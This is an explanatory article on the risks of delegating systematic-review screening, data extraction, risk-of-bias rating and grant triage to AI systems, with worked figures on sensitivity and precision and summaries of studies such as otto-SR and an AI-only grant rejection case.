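# Risks of using AI systems to screen research and appraise evidence

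## What is handed over when an AI system appraises research

An AI evaluator is an AI system whose output ranks, filters, scores or judges research, whether it advises a person or decides alone. Most current ones use a large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on text to read and write language. Medical researchers use AI evaluators to find studies relevant to a treatment, and some funders have tried them on grant proposals. They are also used in the peer review of scientific papers. The risk depends partly on how good the software is, and at least as much on which decisions people stop making themselves. That can be hard to see because the final decision is usually still made in a person's name.

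### Three processes and where AI enters them

A systematic review collects and assesses all the research on one question by a method fixed in advance. Doctors and policymakers rely on such reviews when they write treatment guidelines. The review team first writes a protocol stating the question and the criteria a study must meet, such as being a randomised trial of exercise in adults with chronic back pain. The team then searches databases of published papers with deliberately broad terms, which brings in many irrelevant records. According to *A comprehensive systematic review dataset is a rich resource*, searches that return more than ten thousand records are not uncommon, and on average only 3% of the records are relevant.

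The next step is screening, or deciding which records meet the criteria. At least two researchers independently read every title and abstract and discard the records that plainly fail. They then get the full texts of the rest and decide again, typically ending with fewer than 50 studies. The team extracts each study's results and appraises the study, which means judging how far a reader can believe it. Part of the appraisal is a risk-of-bias rating, an estimate of how likely the study's design or conduct is to have distorted its result. If the studies are similar enough, the team does a meta-analysis, which statistically combines their results into one estimate.

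AI can take over work at nearly all of these points. Cochrane, an international organisation that produces systematic reviews of health care, has designed a trial of AI in 10 to 15 real updates of its reviews. The trial, which Gartlehner describes in *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods*, will compare people working without AI with semi-automated and fully automated versions of abstract screening, full-text screening and data extraction.

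Grant review starts when researchers send in proposals in response to a funder's call. Staff check the proposals for eligibility and may turn some down without asking outside experts, which funders call desk rejection. Expert reviewers score the rest. A panel then discusses the scores and ranks the proposals, and the funder pays for them in that order until the money runs out. *AI in Funding*, a page of the Research on Research Institute (RoRI), reports that UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the UK's national research funder, has a portfolio of projects on AI in three parts of this process: desk rejection, reviewing, and "meta-reviewing", which means reading and synthesising the reviews.

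Peer review is similar. An editor looks over a manuscript and finds reviewers, the reviewers write reports, the authors reply, and the editor weighs all this and accepts or rejects the manuscript. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems that match reviewers to manuscripts, write reviews and produce the meta-review that an editor may use to decide.

### Why institutions delegate

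The people who adopt these systems face heavy screening workloads and reviews that take longer than planned. *Evaluating the relationship between citation set size, team size and screening methods* covers 259 systematic reviews, which began with a median of 3,585 records to screen and a maximum of 215,744. *How long does it take to complete and publish a systematic review* found that teams reviewing animal studies expected to need a median of 6.8 months but took 11.5, and that the median time to publication was 16.2 months.

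Funders face a similar problem. Salmon (2026), in *the challenges of grant assessment reform*, quotes UKRI on very high application volumes and low success rates in some of its calls. Observers partly blame AI for making applications easier to write, though Salmon points out that tighter finances have also left researchers competing for fewer opportunities. UKRI says it is changing its methods because it wants faster decisions and because generative AI has arrived. *UKRI to accelerate research grant funding decisions* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that UKRI wants to speed up decisions by 50% and expects AI to help, along with peer review reforms and measures to manage demand. Large AI conferences also face steep growth in submissions.

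Human screeners also miss relevant studies. *Guidance for using artificial intelligence for title and abstract screening* cites a study of 24,942 screening decisions in which a person screening alone missed an average of 13% of the relevant studies. Two readers miss fewer but take twice as much work, so teams in a hurry often use only one. An AI evaluator that misses 10% of relevant studies is imperfect, but it misses fewer than the average person screening alone did in that study.

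### Four degrees of delegation

The most limited way to use an AI evaluator is to have it rank records for people to screen. The program learns from the first records people screen and keeps re-ranking the rest so that the most likely candidates come up early, but people still read everything. O'Connor, Tsafnat and colleagues (2019), in *A question of trust*, put this at the second of four levels of automation for systematic reviews, above software that only manages files. They note that ranking helps a team finish sooner, because some members can start on later steps while others screen the lower-ranked records, but it does not dramatically reduce the hours spent reading. To save those hours, they argue, the software has to make some decisions independently. This is the main reason teams tend to delegate more once they have started.

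An AI evaluator can also act as a second reader alongside a person. Flemyng and colleagues (2025), in a joint position statement for Cochrane and three other evidence organisations, suggest this for rapid reviews, where a single person often screens the abstracts. How much it helps depends on the rule for disagreements. Suppose the person misses 13% of relevant studies, the AI evaluator misses 5%, and their misses are unrelated. If a study stays in whenever either of them would keep it, the pair lose 0.13 × 0.05, or about 0.7%. If both must agree to keep it, they lose about 17%, which is worse than the person alone. The 0.7% figure depends largely on the assumption that their misses are unrelated, which fails when an abstract is so badly written that it misleads both readers.

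Letting the evaluator exclude items alone is a larger step, because no person looks at the records or proposals it rejects. Cochrane does this in a narrow form. Its Screen4Me service, open only to reviews limited to randomised trials, uses machine learning to remove records that are very obviously not randomised trials and passes the rest to volunteers. A case that went much further came to light in September 2026. In a call for cybersecurity research, a UKRI-supported network called CRANE had used an AI tool for triage, an early sorting that decides which submissions receive a full expert reading. Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported that the tool rejected half of the proposals before any person had read them.

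In the fullest handover, the AI evaluator gives the final judgement, such as the score that settles an award, the decision on a paper, or the rating of how certain the evidence for a treatment is. O'Connor and colleagues' top level, where no human takes part in a task, would cover both this and excluding studies. A doctor or a rival researcher may read a final rating and disagree with it, but few people will dispute the absence of a study they have never heard of.

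The same software can be used at any of these degrees of delegation, so a tool's name and version are a poor guide to how much an institution has delegated to it. Yusuf (2026), in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, had six LLMs score 2,267 UK applications and proposed using the scores to pick out the weakest proposals for quick desk rejection, to replace one human reviewer, or to check the human scores for bias.

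### Facts, criteria and merit

Delegated tasks also differ in what the system has to work out. Anyone can read an abstract and check whether it reports random assignment of patients. Applying a stated criterion can take interpretation. For example, "adults with chronic pain" leaves unclear whether to include a trial that enrolled patients from the age of 16, or one that never says how long they had been in pain. Judging merit means deciding whether a question is worth asking or a result matters, and no text or rule contains the answer. Kong and colleagues find AI strongest on structured tasks whose results someone can check against an outside source, and much weaker on tasks that need scientific judgement or a sense of what is new.

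Experts agree only loosely about merit. In Yusuf's data, the average rank correlation was 0.24 between two reviewers of the same grant applications and 0.38 between two panel members, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Comparing an AI score with one reviewer's score therefore does not show whether the AI score is right.

Data extraction can require judgement, even though it looks like copying numbers out of a paper. *PRISMA 2020 explanation and elaboration*, the commentary on the standard reporting guideline for systematic reviews, gives the example of a trial that measures pain with two questionnaires at two points in time. If the review's protocol defines the outcome as pain within six months, all of those results fit, and someone has to choose among them. Flemyng and colleagues therefore count extraction among the uses of AI that make or suggest judgements, and want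 review authors to declare it as they would declare AI ratings of bias.

A criterion such as feasibility can also hide a judgment of merit. Trattner and LaRosa (2026), in *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, imagine two proposals about AI-driven news systems. One concerns a language with few speakers and has no dataset, no agreed measure of success and no partner in the news business. The other concerns English and already has data and early results. A panel could reasonably call the English project more feasible, but if readiness keeps deciding the competition, the less widely spoken language will remain neglected. An AI evaluator that applied the feasibility criterion flawlessly would produce the same outcome in every funding round.

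### Measuring a filter

Four quantities describe how an AI evaluator performs as a filter. Prevalence is the share of all items that are relevant. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of relevant items that the evaluator keeps. Specificity is the share of irrelevant items that it rejects. Precision is the share of kept items that are relevant. Measuring any of them requires a trustworthy list of correct answers, and in research those answers are often open to dispute.

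Take a search that returns 10,000 records, of which 100 are relevant, so that prevalence is 1%. An evaluator with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 90% sorts them like this:

| | Relevant | Irrelevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 95 | 990 | 1,085 |
| Rejected | 5 | 8,910 | 8,915 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The system finds 95 of the relevant records and misses 5. It keeps 1,085 records in total, so its precision is 95 divided by 1,085, or about 9%. Roughly ten of every eleven records it keeps are irrelevant, but the team now has 1,085 records to read instead of 10,000.

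Precision is low because relevant records are rare. In *Guide to Using AI in Literature Searching and Screening for Evidence Syntheses*, Grainger and Singsaas give an example with the same 90% specificity and a sensitivity of 90%, but 50 of the 200 records are relevant, and precision is 75%. Real reviews are much closer to the 1% case. *Compact large language models for title and abstract screening in systematic reviews* tested models on three reviews in which people had finally included 1.0%, 0.1% and 0.5% of the records. Precision measured on a test set rich in relevant studies is a poor guide to precision in such reviews.

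Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is even more misleading. The evaluator in the table is right about 9,005 of 10,000 records, an accuracy of 90%. An evaluator that rejected every record would be right about 9,900 of them, an accuracy of 99%, but would find no relevant records.

### Errors that nobody sees

A reader checks the 990 irrelevant records that the evaluator kept and discards them. This corrects the mistakes but takes time. Booth, in *Study Selection*, gives 4.3 to 5 minutes for screening one full text, so a team that went straight to the full texts would spend about 80 hours on these records. But nobody opens the 5 relevant records that the evaluator rejected, so nothing in the finished review shows that they are missing.

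The team likewise knows more about the evaluator's precision than about its sensitivity. It can calculate precision from the records it reads anyway. To calculate sensitivity, it would need to know how many relevant records are among the 8,915 rejected ones, and reading those is the work it wanted to avoid. A spot check is of limited help. If the team reads 500 rejected records chosen at random, it has about a three in four chance of finding none of the 5 missing studies. If the evaluator had wrongly rejected 20 of the 100 relevant studies, the same check would still find none of them nearly a third of the time.

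Cochrane's planned trial takes account of this asymmetry. For abstract screening, it sets no minimum specificity, but it will drop a tool if measured sensitivity is below 80% or if the upper end of the margin of error is below 95%. Those figures come from a survey of users' expectations, and Thomas and Hair acknowledge in *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)* that the field has not agreed on what is good enough.

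A rejected grant application is easier to challenge than a study left unread, because the applicant is told of the rejection and can protest. Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by 'AI triage' to be reassessed* (2026) reported that the CRANE network agreed to reassess every application in the call after academics objected to the triage. But the academics objected to the use of AI itself. An applicant who suspects that a particular decision was wrong has little evidence, because the project that would have provided it never took place.

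### A person who reads only the top of the pile

Many real arrangements seem to fall between the degrees of delegation. The system ranks all the records, and a person reads from the top, stops at some point and formally makes the decision. *Individual versus group-based interventions*, a systematic review of programmes for physical activity and health, is a well-documented example. Its searches produced 8,052 records. Two researchers read 4,987 of them and verified every final inclusion, while a machine-learning tool excluded the other 3,065 as irrelevant. The team was more cautious than the tool's developers advise. In the part of the search where it used the tool, it read 51% of the records, and the developers recommend 5% to 35%.

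The tool only set the order of the records that the researchers read, but it alone excluded the 3,065 that they did not read. The human check on inclusions could not bring any of those back. If only one in a thousand was eligible, the review lost about three studies, which matters when a typical review includes fewer than 50. Similarly, a funding panel that receives only the top half of an AI ranking cannot bring back a proposal from the bottom half, however freely it debates the ones it receives.

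When software ranks records for screening, the ranking excludes some of them only if people stop reading before the end of the list. *MSCA HOPE*, a protocol for reviews of physical education in hospital schools, permits software to prioritise records but has two people assess every title and abstract, so the ranking cannot exclude any. *PRISMA 2020 explanation and elaboration* warns that nobody can be sure when it is safe to stop reading, and asks authors to state whether they excluded any records on a machine's assessment alone.

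Researchers have always left most of the literature unread, and a search string drops every paper that lacks the right words. These losses are as invisible as those from an AI system's ranking, which is a reason not to treat the older methods as safe. But an outsider can read a search string, criticise it and run it again. When an AI system ranks a study 5,000th and the team stops at 4,900, there may be no recorded reason for anyone to criticise.

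## Screening studies for systematic reviews

Screening is probably the best-measured use of AI evaluators in research. *Faster but Not Truer, Part 1*, an October 2026 review of AI in health economics, finds that the evidence on performance is strongest for screening, but also most consistently misread. LLMs miss far fewer relevant studies than people do in some tests, but miss a third of them in others. Much of the difference comes from how researchers ran the model and what they counted as a miss.

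### From criteria to a decision

Unlike ranking software, an LLM can start screening before people have screened any records, because the review team puts the eligibility criteria in a prompt, the model's written instructions. The prompt also contains a record's title and abstract, and the model answers "include" or "exclude", sometimes with a reason. A short program repeats this for every record the search found. People or the model then screen the full texts of the included records.

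Screening with AI can save a lot of time. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä, 2026) cites an earlier measurement that a person takes about 89 seconds to screen one paper. At that rate, one reader would need almost 250 hours to screen 10,000 records, and the usual method requires two readers.

Many teams ask the model for a rating instead of a yes or no, so that they can choose the cut-off. In *Compact large language models for title and abstract screening in systematic reviews*, three small models rated each record from 0 to 100. For a review of vitamin supplements against COVID-19, cut-offs of 25 and 50 kept between 87.5% and 93.1% of the records that people had kept at the same stage. A cut-off of 75 raised specificity above 90% for all three models, but one model's sensitivity fell to 73.6%. The best cut-off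 also changed with the topic. For Llama 3.1 8B, it was 65 in one review, 97 in another and 55 in the third, so a team can't safely reuse a cut-off from a published test.

A cautious team can set the cut-off very low. *Accuracy of Cloud-Based Large Language Models to Screen Abstracts* (2026) had a small OpenAI model score every abstract five times, from 1 (definite exclusion) to 5 (definite inclusion). The study's "safe" rule kept any abstract with an average score above 1, so an abstract was excluded only if it scored 1 all five times.

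Changing the wording of the prompt has a similar effect to changing the cut-off. In *Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses*, Adam, Abosabie and colleagues (2026) wrote 515 prompts and tried each with three open models on four medical reviews, once using titles and once using abstracts, for a total of 12,360 runs. Average sensitivity was 83.6%, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points. The table applies the study's rates to the earlier example of 10,000 records, 100 of them relevant.

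| Prompt | Sensitivity | Specificity | Relevant studies missed | Records left to read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most sensitive | 98.8% | 8.7% | 1 | about 9,140 |
| Average of all 515 | 83.6% | 36.6% | 16 | about 6,360 |
| Best balance of sensitivity and precision | 72.2% | 66.1% | 28 | about 3,430 |

The most sensitive prompt contained the sentence "You are a world-class clinical researcher" and instructions for formatting the answer, but no eligibility criteria. With it, the model kept almost every paper, so it missed almost no relevant ones. Adding the review's criteria made the models more selective and lowered sensitivity by about 5 percentage points. Adam and colleagues estimate that the most sensitive prompt would save about one week of a 67-week review, and the balanced prompt between eight and nine weeks.

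The percentages come from 2024 versions of Llama 3 and Mistral Large, so they are out of date. Any given model still involves a trade-off between missing fewer studies and leaving less to read, though a better model can improve on both.

### otto-SR

The strongest published result of that kind comes from otto-SR, an LLM-based system that screens studies, extracts their data and rates their risk of bias. It was built by a group led by Christian Cao at the University of Toronto. The 2026 abstract of *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* reports tests of the system in four phases. According to UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR* page, it uses two OpenAI models from early 2025, GPT-4.1 for screening and o3-mini for data extraction. Outsiders can't easily repeat the tests because, according to the same page, the developers had not released the system publicly as of 2026.

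The first phase measured screening on 32,357 citations from five systematic reviews. The reference standard, meaning the answers treated as correct, was the original authors' decisions after reading the full texts. otto-SR had a sensitivity of 96.7%, against 81.7% for the human workflow. Specificity was almost the same, at 97.9% and 98.1%, so otto-SR did not find more relevant studies simply by keeping more records of every kind. In the 10,000-record example, otto-SR would miss about 3 of the 100 relevant studies and leave about 300 records to read. The human workflow would miss about 18 and leave about 270.

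The 2026 abstract describes the human screeners as graduate-level researchers. In a conference version from May 2026, Cao describes a comparison with "traditional dual human workflows", which suggests that two people screened each record. The screeners seem to have been trained outsiders, not members of the five review teams, whose decisions were used as the correct answers.

The second phase tested data extraction on 4,495 data points from 495 studies. otto-SR was right on 93.1% of them and the human researchers on 79.7%. The third phase compared risk-of-bias ratings for 345 studies and had no human comparison group. Agreement was 0.98 on the standard tool for randomised trials, 0.95 on a tool for observational studies and 0.74 on one for studies of diagnostic tests, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. For both phases, the researchers built the reference standard by adjudicating the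 original reviews' extractions and ratings blind.

In the fourth phase, otto-SR redid and updated the main analyses of 12 Cochrane reviews, starting from 146,276 citations. It found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews. It wrongly excluded a median of zero studies per review (interquartile range 0 to 0.25), so it probably missed at least one study in about three of the 12 reviews. Some of the 50 extra studies may have been published after the original searches, so the human reviewers did not necessarily miss all of them.

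Two people reviewed every discrepancy in this phase and verified otto-SR's screening and extraction outputs before these went into the meta-analyses. In the new analyses, two reviews gained statistically significant effects and a third lost significance. These changes therefore came from otto-SR combined with two human checkers. Cao's conference version attributes them to otto-SR without mentioning the check, and describes the performance as "superhuman". It also says the work took two days, compared with roughly 12 work-years by the traditional method.

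The original abstract, which Price (2025) reproduced when the preprint appeared, presented otto-SR as an end-to-end workflow from initial search to analysis. The 2026 abstract covers only three tasks and does not mention automating the search.

### Results from other models and reviews

A much smaller test illustrates how uncertain such percentages can be. *Validating Large Language Models for Title-Abstract Screening in Low-Prevalence Systematic Reviews* (2026) tested five models on 500 records drawn at random from a review of urban green space and mental health in poorer countries. Human reviewers had kept only 8 of the 500. The researchers gave all five models the same prompt and told them to be lenient.

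| Model | Relevant records found, of 8 | Irrelevant records kept | 95% confidence interval for sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8 | 70 | 68% to 100% |
| Mistral Large | 8 | 149 | 68% to 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 7 | 61 | 53% to 98% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7 | 61 | 53% to 98% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 3 | 10 | 14% to 69% |

DeepSeek V3 had the highest accuracy of the five, at 97%, although it missed most of the relevant records. Gemini 2.0 Flash missed none, but there were only 8 to find, so its true sensitivity could still be below 70%. The researchers also refined their prompt using outputs from the same 500 records, which may have slightly inflated all the results. The test is large enough to show that DeepSeek V3 was a poor choice for that review with that prompt, but far too small to rank the others.

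Sanghera, Thirunavukarasu and colleagues (2025), in *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles*, tested LLMs on records from 23 Cochrane reviews. On a development set of 800 records, balanced between relevant and irrelevant, the most sensitive LLM set-up found every relevant record, while the most sensitive human researcher found 77.5%. The team then tested the best combinations of model and prompt on 119,695 records from repeats of the original searches. Sensitivity ranged from 75.6% to 100%. Precision had reached 92.7% on the balanced set but fell to between 0.4% and 9.6% here, because relevant records were much rarer.

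They also tried ensembles, which combine the decisions of several models, or of a model and a person. Of these, 66 reached perfect sensitivity. The reduction in workload ranged from 38% to 99%, so it is hard for a team to plan around an ensemble before trying it on its own topic. The models, all now old, ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *Dual-Model LLM Ensemble via Web Chat Interfaces Reaches Near-Perfect Sensitivity* tested a later ensemble of GPT-5 Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 736 records from 16 Cochrane reviews, and it also did very well. Because 330 of those records were relevant, the estimate of sensitivity is firmer than one based on 8, but the sample gives little information about how many irrelevant records the pair would keep in a real search.

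Newer models still occasionally rank eligible studies far too low. Sung, Altahsh and Garrison (2026), in *AI-Assisted Systematic Review*, had GPT-5 Thinking rank 144,120 abstracts from 25 Cochrane reviews by how likely they were to qualify. They hoped that every included study would rank in the top 15%, or at least the top 500, so that people could skip the rest. Of the main reports of included studies, 79.4% were in the top 15%, but the lowest-ranked one fell below 89% of all the abstracts. The researchers could not tell why some eligible studies ranked so low. They concluded that people still need to read everything, at least when the aim is to find all eligible studies.

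How a team runs a model can matter as much as which model it chooses. *Leveraging prompt-driven generative AI for systematic reviews in digital psychiatry* (2026) used GPT-5 in three modes of the same product. Sensitivity in title and abstract screening was zero in the automatic mode, 25% in the research mode and 86% in the agent mode. The agent mode had the lowest accuracy of the three, at 88%, while the automatic mode had an accuracy of 98% despite missing every relevant paper.

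*Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig, 2026) reports a larger, preregistered comparison. It used a review of what people's gaze means to others, a topic on which relevant papers may never use the obvious words. A review lead screened all 1,131 records, four trained student assistants divided the same records among themselves, and the researchers made seven LLM runs. GPT-5.4 found 82.6% of the studies that later proved eligible when it worked through files of about 100 records, but only 66.8% when it received all the records in one file. The two human workflows did about as well as GPT-5.4 with the smaller files, and all three kept between 42% and 45% of the records.

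They then repeated the GPT-5.4 run with files of 100 under the same conditions. The totals barely changed, but the two runs disagreed on 94 records, including 29 eligible studies that only one run kept. A team that ran the model once would not have seen this disagreement.

In a paper of October 2026, Huotala and colleagues tested the newest models in any of these studies. They compared eight models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with seven from the previous generation on 1,726 papers sampled from 24 software engineering reviews. Their main measure was a correlation with the human decisions, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The average was 0.347 for the older models and 0.365 for the newer ones. Results varied more between reviews than between models, a pattern that *Faster but Not Truer, Part 1* also finds in the medical literature.

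This apparent plateau may not mean that the models have stopped improving. Some eligibility criteria can't be judged from a title and abstract, and even a model that applied every criterion perfectly would disagree with the answer key wherever the original reviewers had made a mistake. Six of the eight new models also ran at a low reasoning effort, although Huotala and colleagues had found earlier that more effort made a negligible difference. Stronger models have come out since, but apparently no screening tests of them have been published. The October result is a reason to doubt that a newer model will solve the problem by itself, but it is a weak basis for predicting how well these stronger models would screen.

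### How many studies people miss

A person screening alone misses an estimated 13% of relevant studies, according to *Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies*, a randomised trial that Gartlehner and colleagues published in 2020. They recruited 280 people through Cochrane Crowd, an online platform for volunteers, trained them, and gave each 100 abstracts on either a drug treatment or a public health topic. Each abstract went to about 12 people. The correct answers came from two published reviews.

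Adam and colleagues report that, in the trial, one person screening alone had a sensitivity of 86.6% and a specificity of 79.2%. With two people per abstract, sensitivity rose to 97.5%. Their own LLM runs on abstracts averaged the same sensitivity as one person, 86.6%, but a specificity of only 30.9%, so the models passed on more than three times as large a share of the irrelevant records.

The 97.5% figure for two people is much higher than the 81.7% found by the dual human workflow in otto-SR's comparison. Otto-SR's 96.7% is about as good as the usual method, and much faster, if two people normally find 97.5%, but it is far better if they normally find 81.7%. The trial measured only abstract screening, while the otto-SR answer key used decisions made after full-text reading. People who wrongly reject some studies on the abstract and more on the full text will find fewer overall. The reviews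 may also have differed in difficulty. Neither study gives a general human error rate, and the 13% figure comes from trained volunteers working alone on two topics.

### Whether human error justifies delegation

These results support the argument that, if people miss more relevant studies than the best AI evaluators do, a review will be more complete when the AI evaluator screens alone. This holds only if both error rates are measured against the same set of correct screening decisions, human and AI misses do similar harm to the review, and someone is equally likely to catch either kind of miss.

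The otto-SR test scored people and software against the same original decisions, so their results can be compared more safely than results from separate studies. In *Development and evaluation of prompts for a large language model*, GPT-4o found 100% of the studies that a review finally included. Its sensitivity was as low as 58% in one part of the test when measured against the records that people had kept at the title and abstract stage. People later excluded many of the records counted as misses. GPT-4.1's one miss in the 500-record test was similar, because the human reviewers had been unsure about that study and excluded it after reading the full text. Comparing a model's score on final inclusions with a person's score on first-stage decisions is therefore unreliable.

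Even a shared answer key can contain mistakes made by the people who compiled it. If the five reviews in otto-SR's first phase missed eligible studies, the system may have been marked down for finding them, which would make the true comparison more favourable to otto-SR than the published one. Missed studies can also make every method look more sensitive than it is. Figalová and colleagues obtained full texts only for records kept by at least one of four chosen workflows, two human and two LLM. They did not obtain full texts for the other 209 records, and any eligible study among them would lower the sensitivity of all four workflows.

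LLM screening errors are probably more systematic than those of a tired person, who overlooks a study here and there. In the 500-record test, most of the LLM errors came from reading a criterion too narrowly. DeepSeek V3 rejected studies about well-being, and about physical activity as a link between green space and mental health, because it did not count them as mental health research. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected a study because it misclassified Serbia as a high-income country, although Serbia was on the review's list of eligible countries. A model that misreads a criterion is liable to repeat the mistake on every similar record. The review can then lose a whole line of research, which may distort its conclusion more than losing the same number of scattered studies.

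This difference isn't absolute, because two people who agree on a narrow reading of a criterion will make the same systematic mistake, and GPT-5.4's two runs show that LLM errors are partly a matter of chance. In the gaze review, GPT-5.4 agreed with the lead reviewer on 71% of the records and with the student team on 74%, while the two human workflows agreed with each other on 73%. An LLM that disagrees with a person about as often as another person does could be a useful second reader, as long as the team keeps the studies that only one of them picked. The evidence for that role is considerably better than for letting the model screen alone. *Faster but Not Truer, Part 1* reaches much the same conclusion, with people settling the disagreements.

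LLM screening is in some ways easier to correct than human screening. The model can give a written reason for every exclusion, and if the team finds that it has misread a criterion, they can fix the prompt and rescreen all the search results overnight. Few teams would ask two people to repeat 250 hours of reading. But someone has to notice the mistake first. The researchers in the 500-record test found the error about Serbia by reading the model's stated reasons, and they knew which reasons to read because human reviewers had already screened the same records.

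In otto-SR's fourth phase, too, the two people who checked the discrepancies had the original Cochrane reviews to compare with, so any study that those reviews had included and otto-SR had dropped showed up as a discrepancy. A team starting a new review has no earlier list of included studies, so it could not run the same check unless people screened at least part of the search results.

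## Judging whether a treatment works

Once a review team has chosen its studies, it extracts their results, rates their risk of bias, rates the certainty of the evidence as a whole, and concludes whether the treatment helps. An AI evaluator can do one of these steps well and another poorly, though people often group all four as "analysing the evidence".

### One trial, four judgements

*Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reprints the abstract of a 2002 breast cancer trial with the drug names masked. Doctors randomly assigned 400 postmenopausal women with advanced cancer to treatment A or comparator B. The main outcome was the time until the cancer progressed.

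The abstract reports several results that could be extracted, and the person extracting has to know that the review needs the hazard ratio, which compares the rates of progression over the whole follow-up. It was 0.92, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.74 to 1.14, so A may have cut the rate of progression by as much as 26% or raised it by as much as 14%. The median time to progression, 5.4 months with A and 3.4 months with B, looks like a clear gain. Among women whose tumours responded, the response lasted 19.0 months with A and 10.8 with B, but only 17.5% of each group responded, about 70 women in all. The person extracting also has to know that a comparison of responders no longer compares the randomised groups.

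The trial was double-blind, which helps its risk-of-bias rating. The abstract omits how the researchers concealed the random allocation and how many women dropped out, so the rater needs the full paper. The rater also needs the trial's protocol to check whether the researchers reported the outcomes they had planned. The published abstract leaves out one secondary outcome, time to treatment failure, on which the two drugs did not differ significantly.

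Reviewers usually rate certainty with GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which sorts the evidence on each outcome into four levels. As *Patient Education and Self‐Management in Adults With Temporomandibular Disorders* explains them, "high" means that the reviewers are very confident the true effect lies close to their estimate, and "very low" means that it is probably substantially different. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high and other evidence at low, a rule that *Dermal Scaffolds in Complex Extremity Wound Reconstruction* applies. Reviewers then lower the rating for any of five reasons, which the protocol *Prevalence of eye diseases among prison inmates in Sub-Saharan Africa* lists:

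- risk of bias in the studies
- inconsistency, meaning unexplained differences between their results
- indirectness, meaning that the patients, treatments or outcomes differ from those in the review's question
- imprecision, meaning wide confidence intervals or too few patients
- publication bias, meaning that studies with disappointing results may have stayed unpublished.

If the breast cancer trial were the only one, a reviewer would probably rate the evidence down at least one level for imprecision, because the interval runs from a useful benefit to some harm. Whether the interval is too wide depends on how large an effect would matter to patients, which the reviewer can't determine from the paper. The reviewer might rate the evidence down another level for indirectness if the question concerned all women with advanced breast cancer, because the women in the trial had disease that had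 already progressed on hormone treatment.

The trial's conclusion was that A was "at least as effective" as B, but the data don't show that A is either better or equally good. To show that it is equally good, researchers have to set in advance how much worse A could be and still count as equal, and the abstract gives no such limit. A cautious reviewer might call the effect uncertain, though a doctor could still reasonably offer A to a patient who tolerates B badly.

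### Extracting the numbers

LLMs extract a study's background details more accurately than its results. *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction* (Oami, Okada and colleagues, 2026) tested three models from 2024 on the 36 studies behind five questions in a Japanese sepsis guideline. The models extracted 82% to 92% of background items, such as study design and patient characteristics, without error, although an item counted as error-free if about 80% of it was right. For outcome data, the range was 28% to 81%. Each model repeated the extraction three times, several weeks apart, and its outcome data were consistent 45% to 66% of the time.

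Most of the errors were omissions. In its first session, Claude 3 Sonnet made 31 errors in outcome data, of which 26 were missing values and two were invented values. Missing values are fairly safe errors because a checker can see them. *Analysis of article screening and data extraction performance* (2025) reports a sensitivity of 0.98 but a specificity of 0.42 for a platform built on GPT-4 Turbo, which its developers and their collaborators tested on studies of the cost-effectiveness of pneumonia vaccines. The platform rarely left out a value that was in the paper, but it often made errors that are harder to see, filling in a wrong value or supplying one where the paper had none. It did worst on tables, where trials report many of their results.

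Some newer systems have done better. otto-SR extracted 93.1% of data points correctly. In *AutoForest* (Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 83% on 32 forest plots (charts that display a meta-analysis) from 18 Cochrane reviews. Four clinical experts and four graduate students did the same work by hand, and then by correcting the software's output.

| | Correct by hand | Software alone | Software, then human edits | Time by hand | Time with software |
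|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 36.9% | 83.3% | 86.4% | 54 min | 27 min |
| Experts | 45.8% | 82.5% | 90.2% | 70 min | 30 min |

The results by hand are too poor to represent ordinary review work, since the human researchers in the otto-SR test got 79.7% right. The participants' corrections to the software's output are more informative. Experts removed fewer than half of the software's errors, and students removed about a fifth. These shares are rough because there were only eight participants, but they give reason to doubt that output is correct just because a human has checked it. The participants were also taking part in a test of the software, so they were probably more alert than someone who has already checked hundreds of trials.

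### Rating risk of bias

Cochrane's current tool for randomised trials, RoB 2, divides bias into five domains. For each domain, the rater answers factual "signalling questions", such as whether patients knew which treatment they were getting. Published rules turn the answers into a rating of low risk, some concerns or high risk. The overall rating generally equals the worst domain rating, though concerns in several domains can raise it. With the older tool, RoB 1, the rater judges each type of bias directly.

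Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?*, tested whether ten LLMs could follow the RoB 2 rules. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, almost always recognised when an earlier answer made a later question irrelevant (98.9%). But its rating for a domain matched the rating that followed from its own answers only 87.6% of the time. Each assessment covers five domains, so at that rate only about half of assessments would have no mismatch. Gemini was consistent throughout in 45.1% of assessments, and GPT 5.1 in 23.8%.

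These figures measure consistency, not agreement with human reviewers. A simple remedy for inconsistency is to have the model answer the signalling questions and ordinary software apply the rules. Pronesti and colleagues' system offers this option, and Huang and colleagues found that enforcing the rules raised accuracy by 2% to 24%, depending on the model. Enforcing the rules doesn't help if the model answers the questions incorrectly.

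Agreement with human ratings is much lower. Researchers usually measure it with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials* (Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues, 2026) tested four LLMs from early 2025 on the full texts of 200 trials. Kappa ranged from 0.27 to 0.39 on RoB 1 and from 0.06 to 0.13 on RoB 2. The models failed to find publicly available protocols, even after correctly identifying the trials' registration numbers.

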